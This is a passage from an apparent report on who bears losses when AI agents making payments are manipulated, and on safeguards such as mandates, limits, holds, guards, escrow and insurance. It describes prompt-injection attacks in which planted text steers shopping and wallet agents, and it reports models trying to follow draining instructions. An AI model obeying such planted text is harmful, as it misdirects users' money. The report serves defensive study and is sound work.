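Debi and colleagues attacked an earlier version of AP2, which had separate mandates for the user's goals, the basket and the payment. They built a shopping system with four agents, acting for the user, the merchant, the payment processor and the wallet. All four ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system followed the procedure for a user who is present and approves each stage. The test request was for outdoor basketball shoes.

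The researchers ran 30 trials, ten without an attack and ten with each of two attacks. The instructions planted in a product description put the attacker's product first in the ranking in all ten trials of that attack. In six of those trials, the product clearly conflicted with what the user wanted, for example because it was the wrong brand. No irrelevant product came first in the ten trials without an attack.

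In the other attack, a dishonest user typed requests meant to reveal other customers' stored details. The system exposed those details in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to in three more. It failed to check the user's identity, so the result is little evidence about the value of signed mandates. The current specification requires ordinary code, not a language model, to carry out such checks.

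The ranking attack is more relevant to liability, because the agent prepared the mandates after reading the planted text. Debi and colleagues conclude that AP2 can guarantee that a transaction matches what the user approved, but not that the agent's decision was sound. The record can therefore be valid even if the user did not want the payment.

The experiment supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it counted an attack as successful if the product came first in the ranking, whether or not anyone bought it. A user who is present would see the basket before paying and might notice the wrong brand. The problem is probably worse when the user is away, because nobody looks at the basket, but the study did not test that.

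### Has the specification changed?

In April, Google announced version 0.2 along with the donation to the FIDO Alliance. The new version replaced the three mandates with the current two and their open and closed forms.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, part of the new version, assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and tells companies to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on limits the user sets. If a tricked agent tries to buy something outside those limits, the merchant or a payment company should refuse the purchase.

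This could stop some of the attacks in the study. If the user had approved a list of shoes before the agent read the planted description, a shoe of the wrong brand would fail the check. But the limits do little in Case B. With a $400 limit on a $400 appliance, the user can still lose everything he planned to spend. A list of approved shops would have kept the agent away from the fraudulent one, but the user wanted the agent to find a shop for him.

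AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one company wrote a $100.50 limit as 10,050 cents and another read the number as dollars, the agent could spend a hundred times too much. Few users are likely to have encountered this yet. As of July 2026, Lumar, which sells website-analysis tools, listed no verified use of AP2 by an outside company in a live service.

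### Does a valid mandate make a payment authorized?

Mandates protect banks and merchants well against forged orders, because a thief can't sign a mandate without the right key. They can also protect users. If a bank pays more than the mandate allows, the user can prove that the bank should have refused.

If a manipulated payment is within the limits, however, a signed mandate would be strong evidence for the bank under US law, which requires it to prove that a disputed consumer transfer was authorized. British law lets a payer consent in advance to a series of payments, and an open mandate closely resembles that kind of consent.

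If AP2 works properly, the companies involved will block payments outside the user's limits. Most payments that users later dispute will then be within those limits, including those where an attacker steered the agent. An arbiter who treated every valid mandate as proof of authorization would therefore reject nearly all claims of manipulation, whether true or false.

FBT Gibbons calls a purchase "misauthorized" when the user delegated something and the system worked as designed, but the result wasn't what she meant to allow. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent that books a family vacation within its $5,000 budget, but with nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend. Wagman argues that a signature can show that the user authorized the spending, but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest.

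Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities and to specify when the agent must check with the user, such as before it books anything nonrefundable. That would help with the vacation, but it would help in Case A only if the agent also had to check before paying a new account.

### Case A with a loose and a tight mandate

AP2 began with card payments, and its documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition. Suppose the householder's bank already accepts AP2 mandates for transfers.

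With a loose mandate, the householder tells the agent to pay her invoices, up to 2,500 per payment. AP2 has no standard condition that an invoice must be genuine, so the bank can check only the amount. The fraudster supplies a signed request for 2,000, the agent signs the closed mandate, and every check succeeds. The householder can still argue that she meant genuine invoices, but her evidence would be the fraudster's message and the agent's log, while the bank would have her signed permission.

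A tight mandate names the contractor, the exact amount and his account number. The fraudster's account number doesn't match, so the bank refuses the payment. If the bank pays anyway, the user can show that it ignored her instruction, which would give her a strong claim for a refund in either country.

AP2's standard payee entry contains an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no separate field for a bank account. If the mandate doesn't include the account number, the agent could combine the contractor's name with the fraudster's account, and the mandate might not reveal the problem. The bank could include the number by using it as the identifier or by adding a new condition. But a company must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed, so a new one might block some honest payments until other companies adopted it.

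The tight mandate can also go wrong if the agent drafts it after reading the fraudster's message. The approval screen then shows the contractor's name and the right amount but the fraudster's account number, and the householder probably approves the mandate.

The table shows what she would probably bear if nobody recovered the money.

| What she approved | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Any invoice up to 2,500 | $2,000 | £2,000 |
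| The contractor and 2,000, with no account number | Disputed | Disputed |
| The contractor, 2,000 and his real account | $0 | £0 |
| The contractor, 2,000 and the fraudster's account | $2,000 | Up to £100 |

In Britain, a user who is tricked into personally approving the fraudster's account could have a better chance of a refund than one who gives her agent broad instructions and the agent is tricked. The scam refund scheme normally covers customers who are deceived, but it may not cover payments where only the software was.

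The tight mandate helps her only if she gets the contractor's account number from a source the fraudster can't alter. She could phone the contractor for it and enter it herself, but then she would be doing part of the job she wanted the agent to do.

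## How can an agent's payments be made reversible?

Most bank transfers and blockchain payments have no built-in way to reverse them, but banks, wallet companies and agent providers can add protections. They can cap what an agent may lose, delay a payment so that someone can cancel it, arrange a refund or other correction, or set aside money to cover losses that can't be reversed. For a large payment to a new account, the benefits of a hold of about a day could far outweigh its drawbacks, but only if someone checks the payment during that time.

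### What counts as undoing an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how well someone could recover from them. The classes might apply to payments as follows.

| Class | Meaning | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading an account balance |
| Restorable | The user or agent can put everything back exactly | Changing a draft payment after saving a copy |
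| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Asking a bank to recall a transfer |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Revealing private information to a fraudster |

An exact undo has three requirements. Someone must have a full record of how things stood before, the user or agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A completed transfer to a fraudster meets only the first requirement. A transfer the bank is still holding can meet all three if the customer can cancel it herself.

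Even a full refund may not undo all the harm. If the agent in Case A also sent the fraudster a bank statement, the householder could get her 2,000 back, but the fraudster would still know what was in the statement.

It can be hard to tell in advance which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools that agents can use. They classified 203 as tools that change something, and judged 115 of those irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with help from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, and most of the ratings that differed were stricter.

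Few researchers have built ways to undo what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing an external effect, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Limits and approved payees

A spending limit reduces how much anyone would need to recover. Stantchev's software for x402 payments caps each payment, total spending in any 24-hour period, and spending on each website. The software blocks the payment if its privacy filter crashes. The bank, wallet company or agent provider has to run these checks outside the language model, because text that tricks the agent could also persuade it to ignore its own limit.

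Limits are easy to set, but a fraudster can ask for an amount within them, as in Case A. Daily limits also give less protection the longer a fraud goes unnoticed. With a limit of 500 a day, an agent that pays a fraudster every day for 12 days could lose 6,000.

A list of approved payees is stricter. It would stop Case A, as would a mandate that names the contractor's real account. In Uchibeke's tests, agents restricted to such a list hardly ever paid anyone who wasn't on it. But a person has to approve each new payee, so that a scam email can't get the agent to add an account. That is little work for a household with ten regular bills, but it would not suit the open-ended search in Case B.

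*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes the broader rule that an agent needs explicit permission for any action that nobody can compensate for. This means more interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see when a guard based on their classes would have asked for approval. It would have paused all 29 attacks that they could link to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether the agent was reading or changing something. Both would have asked about 1.6 times per ordinary task. The guard's whole advantage came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, so it may not carry over to payments. Also, nobody answered the requests in the replay, and a busy person might have approved some of the attacks.

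### Checking a transaction before signing it

*Proof-Gated Signing* tests a guard for agents that use a blockchain wallet. The agent can propose a transaction, but only the guard can sign it. The guard first runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain to see how it would change the wallet. It then applies the owner's rules:

- Direct payments go only to approved payees, up to a cap for each.
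- No untrusted program keeps permission to spend the wallet's tokens.
- Programs that the wallet owns stay under its ownership.
- A transaction loses no more than 3% of the value it sends out, plus $25.
- Unexplained losses stay within $5,000 per session.

Finally, the guard turns the expected result into conditions that the wallet checks during the real transaction. For example, if the payee receives less than expected, the wallet cancels the whole transaction. These conditions are needed because an attacker can change something after the guard's check, such as raising a token's transfer fee from zero to 90%. In 50 scripted attacks of this general kind, a guard without the final conditions stopped none, while the full guard kept the attacker from gaining anything.

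The full test had 260 scripted scenarios. The guard prevented 131 of the 140 harmful ones and allowed 117 of the 120 harmless ones. A fixed list of allowed addresses and actions prevented 100 of the harmful ones and allowed 100 of the harmless ones. The guard also blocked all ten versions of an attack much like Case A, in which the agent pays an invoice to the attacker, because the attacker was not an approved payee.

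All nine failures involved a dishonest exchange that took about 1.8% of each trade over 20 to 30 trades. Every trade complied with the rules, so only the session budget stopped the losses, after the attacker had gained between $4,530 and $4,760. A patient attacker could start again in the next session.

A smaller experiment gave real language models control of the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions.

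| Planted attack | Opus | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Fake exchange | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Demand for an extra fee | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| Token giveaway that would drain the wallet | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter stopped it |
| Request to hand over a vault | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter stopped it |
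| Deposit into a fake bridge | Proposed it, but the guard refused | Proposed it, but the guard refused |

The models themselves resisted eight of the 12 attacks. A filter in the software running the agents stopped two more, and the guard stopped the last two. The fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains, looked just like a real one. The guard refused the deposit because tokens would leave the wallet and nothing would come back. It would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason unless the owner had approved it.

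Twenty episodes are too few to estimate how often agents need such a guard. The models also knew they were working on a test system, which may have made them more careful. The evidence that Haiku tried to follow two attacks comes from its own report. The guard's designer also wrote the scripted attacks, so the result of 131 out of 140 doesn't predict how the guard would perform against real ones.

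The guard usually took less than a fifth of a second per check and added roughly $0.10 to $3 in Ethereum fees, depending on how busy the network was. These fees could exceed the value of a small payment. In a separate test of 200 harmless transactions, the guard's session budget alone blocked nine.

### How long should a hold last?

While a payment is on hold, the payer, bank or agent provider can still cancel it. British banks can already delay a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours. On a blockchain, a program can hold tokens in a similar way, as in the Stanford proposal for reversible tokens.

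A longer hold gives people more time to catch a manipulated payment, but it also delays honest payments. A simple model illustrates the trade-off. It uses these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that someone has manipulated the payment.
- *V* is the payment's value.
- *r* is the hourly rate at which people detect manipulated payments.
- *c* is the cost of each hour of delay.
- *d* is the length of the hold in hours.

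If the detection rate is constant, the chance that a manipulated payment gets through the hold unnoticed is e^(−rd). The expected cost is therefore:

expected cost = pV · e^(−rd) + cd

An extra hour is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than the delay costs. The extra hour prevents about rpV · e^(−rd), and setting this equal to *c* gives the best hold:

d = ln(rpV / c) / r

This applies only if rpV is greater than *c*. Otherwise even the first moment of a hold costs more than it saves, so it is best not to hold the payment.

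As an invented example, suppose one payment in a thousand is manipulated, the detection rate is 0.1 per hour and each hour of delay costs $0.02. For a $2,000 payment, the best hold is then about 23 hours. It cuts the expected fraud loss from $2.00 to $0.20 and adds $0.46 in delay costs, for a total of about $0.66. Under these assumptions, a hold is worthwhile only for payments above $200. For a $2 payment, the first hour would prevent about $0.0002 of expected loss at a cost of $0.02.

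Whether a hold is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the fraud. If the detection rate were 0.01 per hour, no hold would be worthwhile for the $2,000 payment, and a 23-hour hold would raise the expected cost slightly, to $2.05. In Case A, the householder learns of the problem only when her contractor complains. If that takes 12 days and nobody checks sooner, a one-day hold only delays the theft. The bank could improve the chance of catching the fraud in time by asking her to confirm the new account number with the contractor, or by warning her that the account is in someone else's name.

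The model also assumes that every hour of delay costs the same, that nobody cancels an honest payment by mistake, and that the fraudster does not adapt. But he might avoid the hold by splitting the $2,000 into 11 payments, each below the $200 break-even point. A bank can counter this by applying the hold to the total sent to a new account. If the agent can read the householder's email, the fraudster might plant text that gets it to archive the bank's warning or confirm the payment, so the warning should go somewhere the agent can't reach. He might also claim that the contractor will walk off the job unless paid today. And an attack on thousands of agents could overwhelm the people who check payments, lowering the detection rate.

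Staged release is a variation on the hold. The agent could send the contractor 20 and wait for him to confirm that it arrived before sending the other 1,980. If the householder checks by phoning the contractor on a number she already had, the fraudster gets at most 20. If the agent checks by replying to the fraudster's message, the fraudster will confirm and get the rest. Both the hold and staged release make an honest contractor wait, and neither suits a train ticket the user needs in five minutes.

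### Refunds and compensating actions

Once a payment is final, usually the only way to correct it is another payment in the opposite direction. Computer scientists call this a compensating transaction. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in AI agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. The pattern divides a long task into steps and pairs each with another that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a train ticket, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The SagaLLM system plans these corrections in advance and runs them in reverse order when something fails.

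This works only if the airline and hotel allow cancellation, which they may charge for. The method suits honest mistakes, such as an agent paying a genuine invoice twice, because the contractor can return the extra money. It does little against fraud, because the fraudster would have to return the money.

A careless correction can cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested restoring a file to a copy saved before an agent's edit, when someone else had edited the file since. The later edits were lost in all eight tests. A more careful method removed only the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. Reversing a payment can also cause damage, because an honest recipient may have shipped goods or spent the money before the bank reverses the transfer.

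*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. Resetting the agent's memory to before the fraudster contacted it could stop it from sending money to his account again, but the 2,000 would still be gone. The agent might also forget that it had paid and pay again, so its provider needs to keep payment records outside its memory.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements among the actions that nobody can reverse. Its proposed undo screen would mark these actions so that users don't assume a rollback will recover the money.

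### Escrow and the Agentic Risk Standard

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. In Case B, an escrow service could keep the $400 until the appliance arrived and return it if nothing came. The service has to decide disputes and will probably charge a fee, and honest sellers have to wait for their money. A fraudulent seller might submit a fake delivery record or steer the agent to a fake escrow service. Credit card buyers can already dispute charges for undelivered goods, so escrow would help most with bank transfers and stablecoins.

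Escrow works less well when an agent needs the user's money to do its job. For such cases, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow with a form of insurance. Two of the paper's seven authors work at T54, the startup that publishes the standard.

Their main example is a user who wants an agent to exchange 10 US dollars for Canadian dollars, for a fee of $2:

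1. The user and the company offering the agent sign an agreement that sets out the task, the fee, the deadline and how to judge success.
2. The user locks the $2 fee in escrow.
3. An underwriter, which accepts risk in return for payment, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20. It also requires the agent's company to put up $1 as collateral.
4. The user pays the premium and the company locks up its collateral.
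5. The system releases the $10 once it has the required approvals. If the user's own AI assistant arranged the job, the assistant must approve the release, and so must either the user or the underwriter.
6. The company exchanges the money and submits a receipt, and an evaluator compares the result with the agreement.

If the job succeeds, the company receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails, the fee returns to the user, who can file a claim stating the cause and amount of the loss, with evidence. The underwriter pays a valid claim up to the policy limit, and the company may lose its collateral. If the underwriter refuses to insure the job, or the user or company rejects its terms, the job can go ahead only if the user accepts the whole risk to the $10.

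In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Hua describes the resulting protection as "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true only if the evaluator judges correctly and the underwriter can pay. In Case A, an evaluator who checked only for a bank receipt for 2,000 might conclude the job had succeeded. The contractor's confirmation would be better evidence.

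Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The simulated underwriter set its premium as follows:

premium = estimated chance of failure × amount not covered by collateral × (1 + loading)

The loading is an extra charge for costs, profit and unexpectedly large claims. With no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. A 10% loading kept it solvent. With a 100% loading, users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

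These reductions leave out the premiums that users paid, so they overstate the savings. The simulated underwriter also knew each job's risk perfectly in these runs. When it mistook every risky job for a safe one, it ended $67,483 in debt. Cheap premiums made cover popular in such runs, and user losses fell by as much as 91%, but a real underwriter that deep in debt could not have paid all the claims. Hua and colleagues consider estimating risk a bigger obstacle than moving the money.

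A hold can lower the cost of insuring a payment. In the earlier example, an insurer would have to charge $2.00 just to cover expected losses on the $2,000 payment. A 23-hour hold would reduce this to $0.20, if the insurer trusted the assumed detection rate.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Some businesses can already buy insurance against manipulated payments. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that went on sale in November for small and medium-sized US businesses. It may cover direct transaction losses from manipulation of an AI tool, actions taken without the required approval, or failed controls. Case A would seem to qualify if the payer were a small firm instead of a householder. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent pays duplicate invoices and pays for cancelled orders, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning the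 money.

Cowbell considers how a firm monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls it uses. It also offers a cyber policy with limits of up to $10 million for companies with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell says this policy explicitly includes AI-related incidents.

Older cyber policies may not cover a manipulated payment. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorized access. A tricked agent may use only the access its owner gave it. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, says the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of credentials. Case A has an attacker, but nobody stole a credential. Some insurers may also decide that a costly choice by an agent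 working as designed is not a cyber event.

The law firm Lowenstein (2025) warns that some insurers will cover a loss only if the insured company followed specific procedures for verifying payments. If the policy requires a phone call before paying a new account and the agent pays without one, the insurer could refuse to cover the loss.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which mainly cover claims by other people. According to the law firm Fenwick, a standard exclusion introduced in January 2026 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers apply to use such exclusions. These exclusions should rarely affect a payment like the one in Case A, because the loss is purely financial.

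### Pricing attacks that hit many agents at once

Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate how often AI agents cause losses. Even with a good estimate for one agent, they could badly misjudge the risk of insuring thousands.

Suppose an insurer covers one $2,000 payment for each of 10,000 firms, and each payment has a one in a thousand chance of being stolen. The insurer charges each firm $3 and collects $30,000. If the thefts are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims, or $20,000. Even in a bad year with twenty claims, it would pay out only $40,000.

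Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that there is a one in a thousand chance of an attack that works on all of them. The expected loss is still $20,000, but the insurer will almost always pay nothing and occasionally owe $20 million, of which its $30,000 in premiums would cover very little. Real attacks would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because firms give their agents different tools, limits and approval rules. The simulation by Hua and colleagues doesn't test this, since each job in it fails independently.

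An insurer could limit how many of its customers rely on the same model, cap its total payout for one attack, or pay other insurers to share the risk. It could also refuse to cover attacks that affect many customers at once. Claims Journal reports that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organizations. Under such an exclusion, a firm might be covered if a fraudster tricked only its agent, but not if the same message tricked thousands of agents.

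## Whom can the victim sue when no refund rule applies?

A victim who gets nothing from a bank or card network can sue the person who received the money, the merchant or the agent provider. A claim against the recipient is usually the easiest to win, but it is also the hardest to collect on. The provider is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay, but its terms may cap what it owes, and negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses.

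Nobody can sue the AI agent itself. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that software cannot pay damages or appear in court.

### Getting the money back from the recipient

In both American and English law, someone who obtains money by fraud generally has to give it back, which lawyers call restitution. Whether the householder in Case A authorized the payment hardly matters to this claim, because the fraudster has no right to the money either way.

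In practice, the victim has an account number but no name, and may need a court order to make the bank identify the account holder. He may be a money mule, someone who lets fraudsters pass money through his account. Suppose he kept 100 of her 2,000 and forwarded the other 1,900, which may be abroad by the time she identifies him. If he knew about the fraud, he owes her the full 2,000. If he honestly believed he was handling payments for an employer, he can argue that he passed the money on in good faith and owes her only 100.

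Restitution works much better against an honest recipient, such as a contractor whose invoice an agent paid twice, because the victim knows the recipient's name and address, and the recipient has a reputation to protect.

### Does the agent's order bind the user?

A user can't get out of a contract with an honest shop just by saying he never saw the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* says every US state except New York has adopted the Act.

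Section 10 of the Act lets an individual cancel some mistaken orders, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. This applies only if the shop's software gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. He must also promptly tell the shop about the error, return the goods or follow the shop's reasonable instructions for them, and have received no benefit from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

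The right probably doesn't cover an error by the user's own AI agent. The standard text, found in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, covers an error "made by the individual", and the commentary limits this to human error. Nevada's version, in Public.Law's *NRS 719.270*, leaves out "by the individual", so a user there could argue that his agent's error counts. He would still have trouble if the agent clicked through the shop's review page, because the shop did offer a chance to correct the order.

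The result could be different if the AI agent belongs to the shop. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that the retailer's terms treat its assistant's orders as authorized by the customer. Target does not guarantee that the assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". If a customer mistakenly asks for 11 lamps instead of one and the assistant buys them without a confirmation step, section 10 should let him cancel despite the terms, because he made the error while dealing with someone else's software. If he asks for one lamp and the assistant orders 11, the shop's software made the error and section 10 probably doesn't help him.

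Another part of section 10 applies if the buyer and seller have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If only one side follows the procedure, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the side that followed it can cancel. A shop that agreed to check signed mandates but skipped the check might lose a sale this way.

Other errors fall under the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. A buyer usually bears the loss from his own mistake unless the seller knew or should have known about it. A household order for 500 apples might alert a seller, but an order for the wrong $400 appliance would not.

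The meaning of "knew" is less clear when software runs both sides of a sale. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program followed fixed rules. That test is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer does not write a rule for each purchase.

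None of these rules would recover the money in Case A, because nothing is wrong with the householder's contract with her contractor.

### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. It treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software fits agency law badly because it can't consent to the relationship and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't affect its behavior.

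Unlike the software, the company that runs it can agree to act for someone and has money to lose. The householder would therefore argue that this company, the agent provider, is her legal agent and uses the software to do the job.

The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES), an industry group, wants agency principles to guide agent payments. Its 2026 report, written with the consultancy FS Vector, relies on three: companies should verify that the user appointed the agent, establish what the agent may do, and have a framework for who is responsible when something goes wrong. According to the group's press release, *CFES Issues Recommendations on Agentic Payments Guardrails in New Report*, existing payments law is mostly a workable basis for this, and industry can help fill the gaps.

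The coalition's members have an interest in that conclusion. FS Vector is also a major sponsor of the group, and its *Agentic Payments* (2026), an invitation to a webinar with Meta, offers advice on getting ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". Agreeing on three principles also doesn't settle the hardest question, how to apply them when an outsider has tricked the agent.

### What would change if the provider were her agent?

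The provider would owe the householder a duty to put her interests first, stay within its actual authority, and use the care and skill that agents normally use in similar circumstances. If it broke any of these duties, it might have to compensate her.

Actual authority covers acts that an agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others costing $100 and $75. This choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss stressed urgency and did not mention price.

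The same test could hurt the householder. If a human bookkeeper received a convincing letter about the contractor's new bank account and reasonably believed that the householder wanted the money sent there, he might have acted within his authority, and she would bear the loss. She has a better argument if the message that tricked the agent contained hidden text, because a careful bookkeeper would not have seen it, or would have become suspicious on finding it. But a court would have to decide whose belief matters, since the software chose to make the payment and none of the provider's staff looked at it.

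Agency also obliges the user, as principal, to honor contracts that the agent makes within its authority and to reimburse the agent's costs. If the provider is the householder's agent, her bank can more easily argue that she gave her credentials to someone who exceeded their authority. She would prefer to argue that the fraudster used the software as his tool. American courts generally let people argue inconsistent positions in the alternative, but winning on one could still weaken the other.

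Kolt (2026) accepts that agency law helps identify problems such as hidden information and divided loyalty. He doubts its usual remedies will work, because AI agents make large numbers of decisions very quickly and people can't interpret them. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Damages against the provider could still give its staff a reason to improve the software, even if nobody could explain a particular decision. A more serious obstacle is that an agent and a principal can agree to a lower standard of care, and the provider writes that agreement.

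### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have decided who bears the loss when someone tricks an AI agent into paying. The closest recent American ruling concerns access to a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court lifted an order barring the assistant from the site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

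A provider in Case A could cite this ruling to argue that the householder made her own payment. The ruling would be of limited help, because the judges were interpreting anti-hacking laws at an early stage of the case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Their reasoning also depended on the fact that only the user's computer communicated with Amazon, while the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity and received instructions back. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result might differ if a company's own servers contacted the site, as they would if an agent logged in to a bank from its provider's servers.

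In another case, a 2024 ruling let discrimination claims against the HR software company Workday proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. PYMNTS reports that the theory applied to Workday's AI screening tool, but the ruling treated the company itself as the possible agent. The householder would also need a court to accept that a software company was her agent, although she would be suing as the principal, while the Workday case was brought by job applicants.

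In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable to a customer who lost money because he relied on its chatbot, which had wrongly told him he could get a discount. The householder's agent may also have told her, wrongly, that it had paid the contractor. But the money had already gone by then, so the false message would matter only if it made her miss a chance to recover it.

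English law has few cases on liability for AI harms. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on the subject on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to cover most cases, according to *AI and liability* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The statement does not bind judges. It covers only harm that the defendant did not intend, so it could help the householder sue the provider but not the fraudster.

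### What the provider's terms allow

The contract between the user and the provider will often decide who bears the loss, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium doubted that these contracts could give consumers significant protection, because consumers rarely read the terms and can't negotiate them.

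A contract's liability cap can matter more than its promises. Suppose the householder pays $20 a month for her agent, and the terms limit the provider's liability to $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. After a year, she could recover at most $240 of her $2,000, even if the provider was clearly at fault. After only three months, the limit would be $100.

British consumers have more protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. It can limit its liability, but not to less than the price the consumer paid, and a court can refuse to enforce an unfair limit. But the company would have a defense if it had used reasonable care and the fraudster fooled its agent anyway.

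Many American terms also require arbitration and ban class actions. Participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims under these conditions. If one attack took $2,000 from each of 10,000 customers, they would lose $20 million in total. If only 1% of them brought claims and each recovered $240, the provider would pay $24,000. Some arbitration clauses let customers use small-claims courts instead. In Britain, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer claiming £5,000 or less.

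### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the householder has to show that the provider owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her loss. The duty is difficult to prove because she lost only money. Courts in many US states apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially when the two sides have a contract. One reason for the rule is that the contract should decide how to share such losses.

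English courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. They make an exception when the defendant took responsibility for a task and the claimant reasonably relied on the defendant to do it. A provider that offers to handle a householder's bill payments seems to fit this exception, but it might have disclaimed that responsibility in its terms. A claim against a separate company that developed the underlying model would be harder, because that company never dealt with the householder.

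Next, she has to show that the provider was careless. The provider could argue that nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection, which AP2's designers also assume. She could answer that a company that expects its agent to be fooled has more reason to ask for approval before the agent pays a new account. Her answer is persuasive because lists of approved payees worked well in Uchibeke's tests.

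The provider might also blame the fraudster, but that is a weak defense if it should have guarded against this kind of fraud. It has a better defense if the householder ignored a warning. A court might then reduce her damages, for example from 2,000 to 1,500 if it thought her a quarter to blame.

### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that one court let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. That case concerned a boy's death. When a victim has lost only money, the economic loss rule usually bars this kind of claim too.

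The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, but it does not settle whether a victim can recover lost money. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, although a court can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too difficult.

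However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Its recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude purely financial loss. A victim in the EU could not use it to recover €2,000 that her agent sent to a fraudster. She might have a claim if the same attack made the agent delete her family photographs. A cryptocurrency owner whose agent destroyed the only copy of his private key could also argue that he had lost data, but a court might refuse to compensate him for the value of the tokens.

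### Consumer-protection law

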